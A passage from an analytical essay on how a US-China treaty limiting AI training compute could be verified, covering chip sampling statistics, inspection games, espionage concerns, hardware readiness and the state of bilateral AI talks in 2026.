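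For chips, *M*/*x* is the number of misused chips. If 10,000 of a million chips are misused, the IAEA's formula gives 300 checks, almost the same as before. The two formulas differ more at small sites. If a state misuses ten of the 100 chips at one site, the first formula gives 29 checks and the IAEA's gives 26. The exact answer is 25, from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA's formula never exceeds the exact answer by more than three in any case relevant to safeguards.

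The manual also covers a cheat who spreads the missing material over several parts of a plant. If inspectors apply the formula to each part separately, using the same *M* throughout, the overall chance of detection is at least the target however the cheat divides the material. Suppose a state has a million chips, split evenly among 20 data centres. The formula gives 15 checks per site. If the state misuses 500 chips at every site, inspectors have only a 14% chance of detecting it at any given site, but a 95% chance of detecting it somewhere. If it misuses 10,000 chips at one site instead, the 15 checks there have a 96% chance of detecting it.

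The manual compares these numbers with a game-theoretic calculation in which the cheat picks the best way to hide and the inspector then picks the best sample. For the fuel plant's largest categories, this calculation gives 479 and 477 checks, while the simpler formula gives 470 and 475. Both methods assume that the list is complete. Dresher (1962) warned in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* that a cheat may tamper with the population the inspector samples from, as a state does when it leaves chips off the register.

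### From a number of checks to a daily rate

A treaty has to specify how often the verifier may request a spot-check, and its drafters can work out that rate from the compute threshold. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes 281,000 chip-hours at peak speed, whether the state uses 1,000 chips or 10,000. If the verifier's requests arrive at random times and fall on random chips, the expected number that hit the run depends only on its chip-hours. The state therefore cannot lower that number by running faster on more chips or slower on fewer.

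For a 95% chance of at least one hit during a run, the verifier must make enough requests to expect three. With a million declared chips and *s* = 1, that takes about 256 requests a day for a threshold of 10²⁴, and about one every four days for a threshold of 10²⁷. Real runs use about twice as many chip-hours because they fall short of peak speed, so half these rates would be enough.

These rates make detection likely only by the end of the run, which may be too late. *Timely inspection and deterrence* addresses this by setting a critical time, the longest a violation may last before inspectors have to find it. In the example with 10²⁷ operations, one request every four days has only a 78% chance of detecting the violation by the time the run is half finished. Doubling the rate brings the chance back to 95%.

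AI verification papers offer a few figures for comparison. Baker and colleagues aim to oversee projects that use thousands of chips for several months. For a project using 5,000 chips for three months, for example, about seven requests a day would be enough. Scher and Thiergart instead ask a data centre to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Cankaya expects automated audits to screen millions of workloads a day, even with sparse random sampling. A million random samples a day would give a 95% chance each day of catching misuse that made up three in every million workloads. Manifold Labs, which rents out strangers' computers, repeats its checks every 72 minutes. At that pace, a million chips in servers of eight would produce 2.5 million server reports a day, far more than the threshold calculation requires, but the reports would contain no information about workloads.

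### What a record of past work changes

If each chip's log covers a whole month and inspectors read all of it, checking a chip reveals any misuse during that month. The share of time, *t*, then drops out of the formula, and the second example needs 300 checks instead of 3,000. The state cannot regain its advantage by moving the work between chips. If it used a different set of 10,000 chips in each tenth of the month, 100,000 logs would contain evidence and 29 checks would be enough.

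The reduction in checks depends on being able to check the entire log. Matching every logged hash to a declared job takes little compute, but re-running the jobs takes much more. If the verifier re-runs only one randomly chosen hour from a chip's month, it has a 90% chance of missing misuse that occupied a tenth of the hours. The number of checks then depends on *t* again, and the verifier needs about 3,000.

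Another advantage of records is that the verifier can return to them. Under Cankaya's design, the verifier can challenge old hashes for as long as the operator has to keep the data, and it can examine the same data with newer software. A state that cheats today would have to guess what audit programs will be able to recognise in several years. But a late audit may discover a model only after the state has finished it, so the verifier still has to take enough of its samples while a run could be in progress.

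### Why 360 chips in five racks are not 360 checks

The formula requires each chip to be drawn independently, but a verifier using group attestation may be tempted to choose whole racks instead. One request to a rack of 72 chips returns evidence on all of them, so the verifier could cover 360 chips by choosing five racks. Picking 360 chips separately would give it a 97% chance of catching a state that misused 1% of its stock, but that figure doesn't apply to the five racks because their chips weren't drawn independently.

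But training runs fill whole racks, because chips in the same rack have the fastest connections to one another. If 1% of racks do only forbidden work and the rest do none, a verifier that checks five racks at random has a 4.9% chance of picking a misused one. It would need to check 299 racks to reach 95%. If the state instead spread the misused chips evenly across racks, checking five racks would be about as good as checking 360 separate chips, but no state would choose that arrangement for a large run.

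The verifier can avoid the problem by drawing individual chips at random from the whole register, so that clustered misuse doesn't weaken the sample. It may also read the whole rack around each chosen chip with little extra work, provided it counts the rack as one draw.

Accidental faults also cluster. A bad firmware update could make thousands of chips fail on the same morning. A secretariat that treated those failures as independent would wrongly conclude that they could not be accidental.

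### False alarms

If one in a thousand checks of properly used chips raises a false alarm, the verifier should expect 0.3 false alarms from 300 checks and three from 3,000. With 3,000 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%. The verifier has the same chance of catching the state that misuses 10,000 chips a tenth of the time, so it cannot tell from a single alarm whether a state is honest.

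Counting the alarms does not help much either. An honest state would produce three on average and the cheating state about six. If the secretariat made an accusation only after seven alarms, it would wrongly accuse an honest state in about 3% of such rounds and fail to accuse the cheating state in 61%. It therefore has to find the cause of each alarm. At 256 checks a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 93 false alarms a year. Remote follow-up would have to settle most of them, because a state that allowed 20 inspections a year could not receive a team for each one.

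The IAEA's sample-size formula has no term for false alarms. It suits checks with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an item is where the records place it. But according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency's technical advisers listed the probability of a false alarm among four terms that needed numbers. The other three were the significant quantity of material, the time allowed for detection and the risk of detection.

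Cankaya warns that the checks deter a state less if it knows it can pass off an alarm as a malfunction, but that the agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every software bug as a violation. He wants engineers to test the system first and catalogue its typical false positives, so that both states know the ordinary fault rate before they argue about unusual faults. The 0.1% used here is an assumption, and Meta's Llama 3 run offers a rough comparison. If each of its 466 interruptions in 54 days had silenced one of the 16,000 chips for a day, about 0.05% of the chips, or one in 1,850, would have been silent at any moment.

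### How long to wait for a reply

A live check has to end before the operator can change what the chip is doing. Let *a* be the time an honest chip takes to answer and *w* the time a cheat needs to replace a forbidden job with a lawful one. A deadline *d* is useful only if

*a* < *d* < *a* + *w*

If *d* is longer than *a* + *w*, a cheater can swap the job, answer correctly and go back to work. If *d* is shorter than *a*, honest chips fail the check.

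This window may be very narrow for a full attestation. Schambach and colleagues measured *a* at 1.16 seconds, and an operator could copy out an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory in about a second over the chip's link to the rest of the server. The operator might not even need to copy the memory, since a training run can restart from its last checkpoint. Stopping the job could take a fraction of a second, and leaving a chip idle breaks no rule. The state would lose a few minutes of work each time, but if it used only 1,000 of its million chips for the run, 256 requests a day would reach one of them about once every four days.

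A tight deadline produces false alarms. The reply times in that experiment had a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds. If they followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of honest replies, or 68 in 3,000, would miss a deadline two standard deviations above the average, at about 1.22 seconds. About four in 3,000 would miss a deadline three standard deviations above it, at about 1.25 seconds. The experiment left out long-distance network delays, which produce extreme values far more often than a bell curve predicts.

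The timed memory challenges in Cankaya's design could work with deadlines of about a microsecond, and no operator could change jobs that quickly. He estimates that on a carefully tuned connection, the timing noise is about a tenth of the extra delay from fetching data from another server. However, the measuring device would have to be close to the machine, and the state could load the expected data in advance. Filling the whole memory with the verifier's data, as in a wipe, would prevent this but stop normal work while it lasted, so a treaty could use it only occasionally.

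Another option is to separate collecting the evidence from explaining it. Once a network tap has sent out its hashes, the treaty can give the operator days to produce the matching data, so a power cut or a slow technician need not become an incident.

### Letting both sides trust the draw

IAEA inspectors in 1982 drew their samples with a random number table, a pocket calculator or a computer. This prevents unconscious bias, but a rival state would want more assurance. The prover may suspect that the verifier is aiming its requests at one secret laboratory, while the verifier needs to keep its choices hidden until it sends each request.

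Commit-and-reveal, a standard cryptographic technique, can satisfy both. In the running example, one month's draw could work as follows, where *H* is a hash function.

1. The prover numbers every chip on its register, and both states store a hash of the list. The prover can no longer reorder it to suit the draw.
2. The verifier picks a secret random number *V* and publishes *H*(*V*), which commits it to *V* without revealing it.
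3. The prover picks its own random number *P* and publishes it.
4. The verifier computes *H*(*V*, *P*, 1), *H*(*V*, *P*, 2) and so on. An agreed rule turns each result into a chip and a time for the request.
5. At the end of the month, the verifier reveals *V*. The prover checks it against *H*(*V*), recomputes the list and confirms that the verifier sent those requests and no others.

The verifier fixed *V* before it saw *P*, so it cannot steer the draw. The prover would need *V* to predict the draw, so staff from its side of the joint secretariat must not have access to *V*. Short periods would limit the damage if someone stole it. If the verifier refused to reveal *V*, the treaty could void that month's alarms.

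The draw need not stay secret for records that the operator has already committed to, because a warning no longer helps the operator. Each state could commit to a number, and the two could then reveal their numbers and combine them to make the draw. The state that reveals last can see the result first, and might refuse to continue if the draw looks likely to expose misuse. With 300 checks against 10,000 misused chips, only one draw in 20 would miss them all, so a cheating state would have to abandon 19 draws on average before getting one that did. It could not hide this under a rule that treats a refusal to reveal as a failed check.

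The states could also use a public randomness source, such as a service that publishes a new random number every minute, so that neither state could influence the draw by holding back its own number. But whoever runs the service might learn the numbers early or choose them, and China would be unlikely to rely on a service run by the American government. Hashing the public number with secret numbers that both states had committed to beforehand would reduce this risk. A public source suits audits of old records better than live checks, since the prover would learn the selection at the same moment as the verifier.

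### When an inspector has only a few inspections

A few hundred electronic requests a day cost little. Visits and large re-runs cost much more and expose more secrets, so the host will probably insist on an annual quota, as governments did for missile bases. The verifier then has to decide when to use its inspections, knowing that the host can count how many it has used.

Dresher studied this problem at RAND in 1962, with limits on arms production and a nuclear test ban as his examples. In his basic game, an inspector has *m* inspections for *n* periods, and the other side may commit one violation. An inspection in the same period always exposes it. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the solution for a general penalty. Count a successful violation as a gain of 1 for the cheat and a failed one as a loss of *b*, and define

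*s*(*n*, *m*) = the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *b*^(*m* − *i*) for *i* from 0 to *m*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. The function *s*(*n*, *m*) is unrelated to the recognition chance *s* used earlier. The inspector should inspect in the first period with probability *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*), then apply the same formula to whatever remains. The cheat can expect to gain C(*n* − 1, *m*) / *s*(*n*, *m*).

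The smallest case has one inspection, two periods and *b* = 1. The inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/3. If the cheat violates immediately, it loses 1 a third of the time and gains 1 otherwise, for an average gain of 1/3. If it waits, it can violate uncaught in the second period whenever the inspection has already been used, which also gives an average gain of 1/3. If the inspector tossed a fair coin instead, the second period would be unguarded half the time, and the cheat could gain an average of 1/2 by waiting. Holding inspections back helps the inspector because an unused inspection can still deter later violations.

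An inspector with three inspections to use over twelve months should use the first in January with probability 22%, slightly less than the 25% that an even spread would give. The cheat's expected gain is then 0.55. Seven inspections would reduce it to 0.10. Three inspections with a penalty four times the gain would reduce it to 0.22, so a heavier penalty can replace some inspections.

Von Stengel's main extension allows several violations with different rewards. For example, a state might divert a little nuclear material at a time and benefit only once it has enough for a bomb. A long training run has the same structure. If a run needed four months of forbidden work before it benefited the state, and the state could pause between those months, three inspections a year would hold its expected gain to 0.19 instead of 0.55. The inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many violations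 have already succeeded, which matters because the inspector would not know. The model assumes that an inspection never misses a violation in progress.

The game theorist Michael Maschler added in 1966 that the inspector can do better by announcing its inspection probabilities in advance and sticking to them, while keeping the actual dates random. As von Stengel explains, the other side then acts legally as long as any inspections remain. This result applies where a proven violation hurts both sides, as it probably would under a treaty. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extended the approach to inspections that can raise false alarms.

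Later work studies how quickly inspectors find a violation, which matters more for a training run than whether they find it eventually. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) modelled this as a sequential game. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a study for the European Commission, calculated the expected detection time from the number of inspections and the chance that each one misses a violation. It points out that a few thorough inspections can detect a violation as quickly as many superficial ones. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) found that the inspector does equally well whether it fixes its dates at the start or decides as it goes, even against an operator who adapts to each visit. If that result carries over to chips, a verifier would lose nothing by committing to a secret schedule in advance, as commit-and-reveal requires.

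Under all of these models, once the verifier has used the last inspection in its fixed quota, the host can break the treaty without risking another inspection until the next year begins. A treaty could close this gap by fixing the probability of an inspection instead of the number. If each day brought a 5% chance of an inspection, the host would receive about 18 a year, usually between 10 and 27, and could never be sure that the last one had passed. But the host would have to give up a firm maximum, which a government that regards every visit as an opportunity for spying may be reluctant to accept.

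## Whether rival states could trust and accept the scheme

Fear of spying could lead a government to limit inspections, refuse monitoring equipment built by a rival, or keep whole data centres out of the treaty to protect the secrets inside. Even if these problems were solved, the government might see no reason to sign.

### Chips from a rival's factory

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for Chinese customers to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 could do either, and NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors or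 kill switches.

The verifier of a compute treaty has to know where a chip is, but does not need the power to switch it off. Ansari regards the main objection to remote shutdown as political, because whoever controls it has leverage over every state that imports the chips. He points out that the IAEA cannot disable a nuclear plant remotely. Some researchers would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. A treaty that only provides warning could leave out remote shutdown, but Chinese engineers would still want to confirm its absence, which is hard in a processor with 80 billion transistors.

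Chinese-made chips raise the same problem in reverse. Each side's concerns depend on who made the chip and where it operates.

| | Operating in the United States | Operating in China |
|---|---|---|
| American-made chips | China may doubt the signed reports | China may fear hidden functions |
| Chinese-made chips | The United States may fear hidden functions | The United States may doubt the signed reports |

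Signed reports are hard to trust when the chipmaker and the prover answer to the same government. The certificates on an H100 all trace back to NVIDIA. If the US government ordered the company to certify 1,000 keys that belonged to no real accelerator, cheap computers could use them to sign reports in place of 1,000 missing chips, and nobody would have to extract a key. A Chinese verifier would see only valid signatures. An American verifier would face the same risk with chips from Huawei.

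American chips in China are the easiest case for an American verifier because China does not control their manufacturer, although it could still attack the chips physically. These chips may make up a smaller share of China's stock over time. The United States allows sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China under licence, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them as China builds its own chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

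### Making the equipment acceptable

Rivals could design some of the equipment together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that verification mechanisms may be a suitable area for cooperation. That conclusion is most convincing for simple parts such as meters, cable splitters and sealed cases. To design a whole accelerator jointly, NVIDIA would have to show Chinese engineers its most valuable work, and either state could use the project to learn about weaknesses or plant them.

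Open designs reduce the need for a shared workshop. Ansari notes that the proposal for flexHEG, the separate monitoring processor, recommends OpenTitan or Caliptra for it. These are published designs for a root of trust, the small circuit that checks a device's firmware when it starts. Engineers in both countries could search such a design for backdoors, but they would also need to know that the factory had followed it.

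For that, they would have to take finished devices apart, and neither side could let the other choose convenient samples. One solution is to supply devices in pairs. Suppose the host provides the monitoring devices. For each pair, the inspecting state picks one device for its own laboratory to dismantle, and the other goes into the data centre. The host does not know in advance which device will go where. If it alters one device in each of *k* pairs, and the laboratory recognises an altered device with probability *q*, the chance that every alteration escapes notice is

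(1 − *q*/2)ᵏ

If the host alters one device in each of ten pairs, it escapes detection about 0.1% of the time when the laboratory recognises every altered device it examines, and 35% of the time when the laboratory recognises only one in five. Altering both devices in a pair would guarantee that the laboratory received an altered one. If the verifier supplied the devices instead, the host would choose which device in each pair went to the laboratory. Either way, the laboratory would examine devices that had never held data, so dismantling them would not expose the host's work.

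The calculation assumes that a laboratory has an independent chance of recognising a trick in each device, but a laboratory that cannot recognise a particular trick will miss it in all ten. Testing pairs also doubles the number of devices, which is affordable for network taps but not for a million accelerators.

The remaining option is for each state to use its own verification equipment and analysts, as in the MIRI design. This requires the least trust, but the states may reach different conclusions about the same site. If Chinese devices reported a violation that American devices did not, the dispute would return to the joint secretariat, whose staff come from both countries. Daley suggests that a panel with security clearances, or one that both sides trust, could handle sensitive assessments. The panel would keep its methods confidential but release its conclusions and their margins of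 uncertainty. He accepts that this fails if the parties do not trust the panel.

Separate verifiers look like the best basis for a treaty between rivals, with joint or open designs for the few simple parts both must rely on. But each state would have to keep the other's equipment in its data centres for years.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

That equipment would create the second obstacle. Daley takes the problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who tried to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If the verifier needs at least *a* amount of access to sign, and the host will allow at most *b*, they can agree only if *a* is no greater than *b*.

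For missile silos, *a* is low because satellites can count them without the host's help. Agreement is hardest where a state cannot see enough from outside and its inspectors must enter places that mix forbidden and permitted work, as is often the case with large computing clusters. To check that a declared run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how quickly the host can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a laboratory organises its training.

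Daley thinks better technology only partly solves this problem. It may let the verifier learn more with less intrusion, but the software that helps find a forbidden run can also be used to infer unrelated information from harmless-looking compliance data. For example, a series of reports may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and repeated outages may show how reliable a country's computing base is.

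In the running example, such a conclusion would take very little data. At 256 requests a day, the secretariat would receive about 7,700 replies a month. If 1% of the declared chips were out of service, a month of replies would be enough to estimate that share to within about 0.2 percentage points, and a year to within 0.06. A rival could combine this with satellite images, electricity use, hiring and scientific publications to estimate when a laboratory would finish its next model. It could also store the data, so the host has to consider what future software might extract from it.

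Daley argues that this produces a feedback loop. A host that fears such conclusions releases less data, which leaves the verifier less certain. Better software restores some of that certainty, but it also makes the host assume the worst about any data it does release. The verifier then asks for more access, so stronger monitoring may make agreement harder. Daley bases this argument on the history of arms control, and nobody has measured the effect for AI.

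### Releasing only the answer

Some verification designs are meant to break this loop by releasing only the answer to an agreed question. An essay in Lawfare, a website on national security law, proposes cryptographic proofs that agreed code ran correctly on a state's private data. Amodo favours a similar approach called structured transparency, in which a state proves narrow claims while withholding its model weights, training data and unrelated infrastructure. Dong Ting's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, also supports cryptographic proofs, though for AI safety in general rather than a compute treaty.

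These designs protect models very well. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so 256 answers a day would release less than 12 kilobytes a year, too little to reveal any useful part of a 140-gigabyte model. But an outage rate takes only a few bits to express, so narrow answers about each chip would not prevent the sort of conclusion Daley describes.

The treaty could reveal less information by combining the answers. Each week, a sealed computer in each country could report only whether the country's unexplained chip-hours had stayed below the agreed limit. This would release 52 bits a year per country and hide the pattern of outages. At least one report would still fall within any twelve-day run. However, a bad result would not identify the site, so the verifier would have to ask for more detail. An honest state could avoid those requests by keeping its equipment and records in order.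 None of the published proposals includes this arrangement, and it would work only if both states trusted the sealed computer.

Stored evidence also needs protection. A hash does not directly reveal the message behind it, but someone could identify a short, predictable message by hashing likely versions until one matches. Operators could prevent this by encrypting the traffic or adding random data to it before the tap hashes it.

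With these precautions, better software could not extract more from an answer than the answer contains, which weakens an important step in Daley's loop. But a rival would still learn from the register how many chips a state has and where they are. Inspectors would still see the buildings they visited, and no treaty could control what intelligence services infer from other sources. A proof about private data also cannot show that the data are complete, so the verifier would still need network taps or inspectors to confirm that no work had gone unrecorded.

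Daley therefore wants engineers to measure leakage before a treaty relies on any of these methods. They would test what an opponent could learn from repeated questions and from combining the answers with other data, and the treaty would limit how long anyone could keep the results. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six verification tasks, but these were much narrower than verifying a whole treaty against a hostile state.

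### Military and classified data centres

Access and secrecy conflict most at sites that do military or intelligence work. If a treaty exempts these sites, a state can run forbidden training there, but covering them means putting a rival's monitoring equipment in some of the state's most sensitive buildings.

The size of the exemption the parties could tolerate depends on the threshold. About 32,000 H100s running at peak speed could reach a threshold of 10²⁷ operations in a year. If the treaty capped exempt capacity at half that level as a safety margin, each state could exempt about 16,000 chips, or 1.6% of its declared stock in the running example. With a threshold of 10²⁴, the same calculation gives 16 chips. An exemption could therefore work for a treaty on the largest runs, but a treaty with a low threshold would have to cover classified sites too.

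The verifier would also need to confirm the size of an exempt site without entering it. Inspectors could count the chips going in and out at the gate, much as Americans monitored the exits of the missile plant at Votkinsk. They could also meter the site's electricity, since 16,000 H100s need about 16 megawatts. Continuous readings would show the rival when the site was busy, so the meter could be set to report only whether demand had ever exceeded the limit. Restricting the site to a slow outside connection would make it harder to combine the exempt chips with others elsewhere. These measures borrow from earlier proposals and treaties, but nobody has published or tested them as a package.

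A state could also move classified work out of shared data centres and into the exempt sites. The remaining sites would then be easier to inspect, but the state would have shown its rival which buildings matter most in a war. The classified work is also likely to grow. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. Both militaries would probably press for larger exemptions every few years.

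Covering classified sites would require monitoring that releases only an agreed answer and holds up against a state's best engineers. Managed access would not be enough, because it lets the host hide its screens. Until someone demonstrates such monitoring, a counted exemption under a high threshold looks more realistic.

### What is ready now

Much of the equipment needed to verify a treaty does not exist yet. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware on a four-level scale. Some are listed more than once because a basic version is closer to use than a secure one.

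| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud providers' usage records; recognising training when operators cooperate; rough power monitoring; trade data analysis; physical inspection; cloud access controls; export controls; reporting rules for large runs |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Recognising training despite evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; software that locates chips; a chip registry; commercial attestation; external limits on cluster networks; controls on the chip supply chain |
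| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip counting of operations; attestation of workloads; proof of training; flexHEG; attestation that resists a state; hardware off-switches; remote shutdown; licences that hardware enforces |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | Training that starts only when several parties approve; network limits built into chips |

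His main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most, including on-chip counting, proof of training and hardware enforcement, are also the least mature. Physical inspection is an exception because it suits a treaty and is available now. However, it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

The mismatch may be smaller for the treaty in the running example. Ansari also considers chip registries and power monitoring well suited to a treaty, and neither needs basic research. A treaty that only provides warning does not need off-switches. His finding also concerns an agreement among many states with its own inspectorate. For agreements between two states, he recommends chip location, attestation, export controls and supply-chain controls, some of which already exist. But his model for the two-state case is the American controls on chip exports to China, which give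 China no evidence about what happens in the United States. A treaty that gives its members equal rights would probably also need some of the less mature tools.

Ansari based the ratings on his own reading of published work and did not survey experts. He notes that secret research may be further ahead. Some entries are already out of date. For example, he thought attestation on NVIDIA's chips could not yet cover several GPUs at once, but it now can.

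Ansari takes his hardware lead times from an earlier estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues. They estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If development had begun when Ansari published in April 2026, the mechanisms would come into wide use between late 2031 and spring 2034, long after the late 2027 date that Brundage and colleagues gave for AAL-4.

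Delay matters because the plan depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. A treaty can require them to add a security feature only while buyers have no other suppliers. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, that leverage fades by about 2032, as China builds its own factories and developers learn to train models across scattered sites. In his optimistic scenario, it lasts until about 2036. The security feature would be ready before the earlier date only on the fastest development schedule.

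The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* is more hopeful, although it makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others would require major investment. Much of the difference arises because the two sources estimate timelines for different work. Ansari's longest lead times are for replacing old chips, whereas technicians could add taps, meters and cameras to existing data centres. The Oxford timetable is more relevant to a treaty that relies on such additions, but it assumes a serious effort that governments have not yet started.

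### How much doubt a government will accept

Better equipment will not settle how much certainty is enough. Daley supports this point with Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. During the long debate over a ban on all nuclear tests, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity. This was possible, but how well it would work depended on the rock, the digging and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents assumed the conditions that best suited the cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. Neither side could derive its preferred standard of certainty from the science alone.

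Similarly, opponents of a compute treaty could always describe a slightly smaller hidden cluster or a cleverer way to split a run, and argue that the treaty should not go ahead until the verifier could catch it. Some of these objections would reveal real defects, but others would be what Daley calls "killer amendments", technical-looking demands meant to stop the agreement. A higher standard of detection would also require more intrusive monitoring, which would strengthen the fear of spying.

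Daley proposes testing whether the doubts are justified before negotiating positions harden. The two sides would agree in advance what kind of opponent to assume, disclose who paid for each test, have independent teams repeat it, and publish margins of error. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. At that pace, work on AI that began in 2026 would end in the mid-2040s. Daley therefore wants short test cycles that could start as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones, without waiting for a treaty.

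Chinese and Western researchers have begun to cooperate unofficially on verification. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a study by twelve researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The study draws lessons from past cooperation between the two countries and considers how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. It discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the names, an audit would belong to the first, a cryptographic proof to the second, and monitoring equipment in a data centre to the third. If so, the study's approach resembles the layered scheme, though it is not presented as a compute treaty.

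Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. They are cautious about what is possible now, because some mechanisms are more mature than others and any practical arrangement would need more testing and the involvement of governments and industry. The paper is evidence that experts from both countries can agree on how to describe the problem, but it does not commit either government to anything.

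Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI and national security, interviewed arms control negotiators who were less hopeful and doubted there would be a treaty.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but not about limiting compute. An official AI dialogue was among the main results of the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, while the United States at first issued no matching statement.

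At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to the White House summary quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). Bessent also hoped to discuss protocols for AI agents that escape control and for misuse by groups outside government, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

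Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, he announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account from the state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi called more generally for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

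TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance with the military understanding. That understanding extends one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Reports of the September and November meetings mention neither compute limits nor inspections.

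Trump's statements are mixed. After the September summit he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and said he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Frudd reports that in November Trump told reporters that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he opposed any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also said that whoever wins the AI race "wins".

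That last remark matters more for a treaty than his general dislike of regulation, because Daley's bargain fails if the leading state expects a lasting victory. The state that is behind has more to gain from monitoring. Beijing's early announcement of the dialogue is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence that China would accept American equipment in its data centres. Bessent describes China's chip industry as probably many years behind, so Beijing might also fear that a treaty would reveal the size of the gap.

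Some of the pressure for a different policy comes from the industry. On 28 July leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI development, according to Amodo, which builds such tools. Sputnik reported on 4 December that the companies that signed the voluntary White House pledge in September had agreed to publish a plan by 31 December for technical controls on their models. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They do not cover how much compute a company uses, and they give China no right to check anything.

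The two governments confirmed another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, within their trade talks, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The dialogue could prepare for verification without a treaty if officials compared how each country tests its models, then tried a meter or a network tap on a small cluster that held no secrets. The two sides could also use the incident channel to ask about a suspicious data centre, if they agreed that an undeclared training run counts as an incident.
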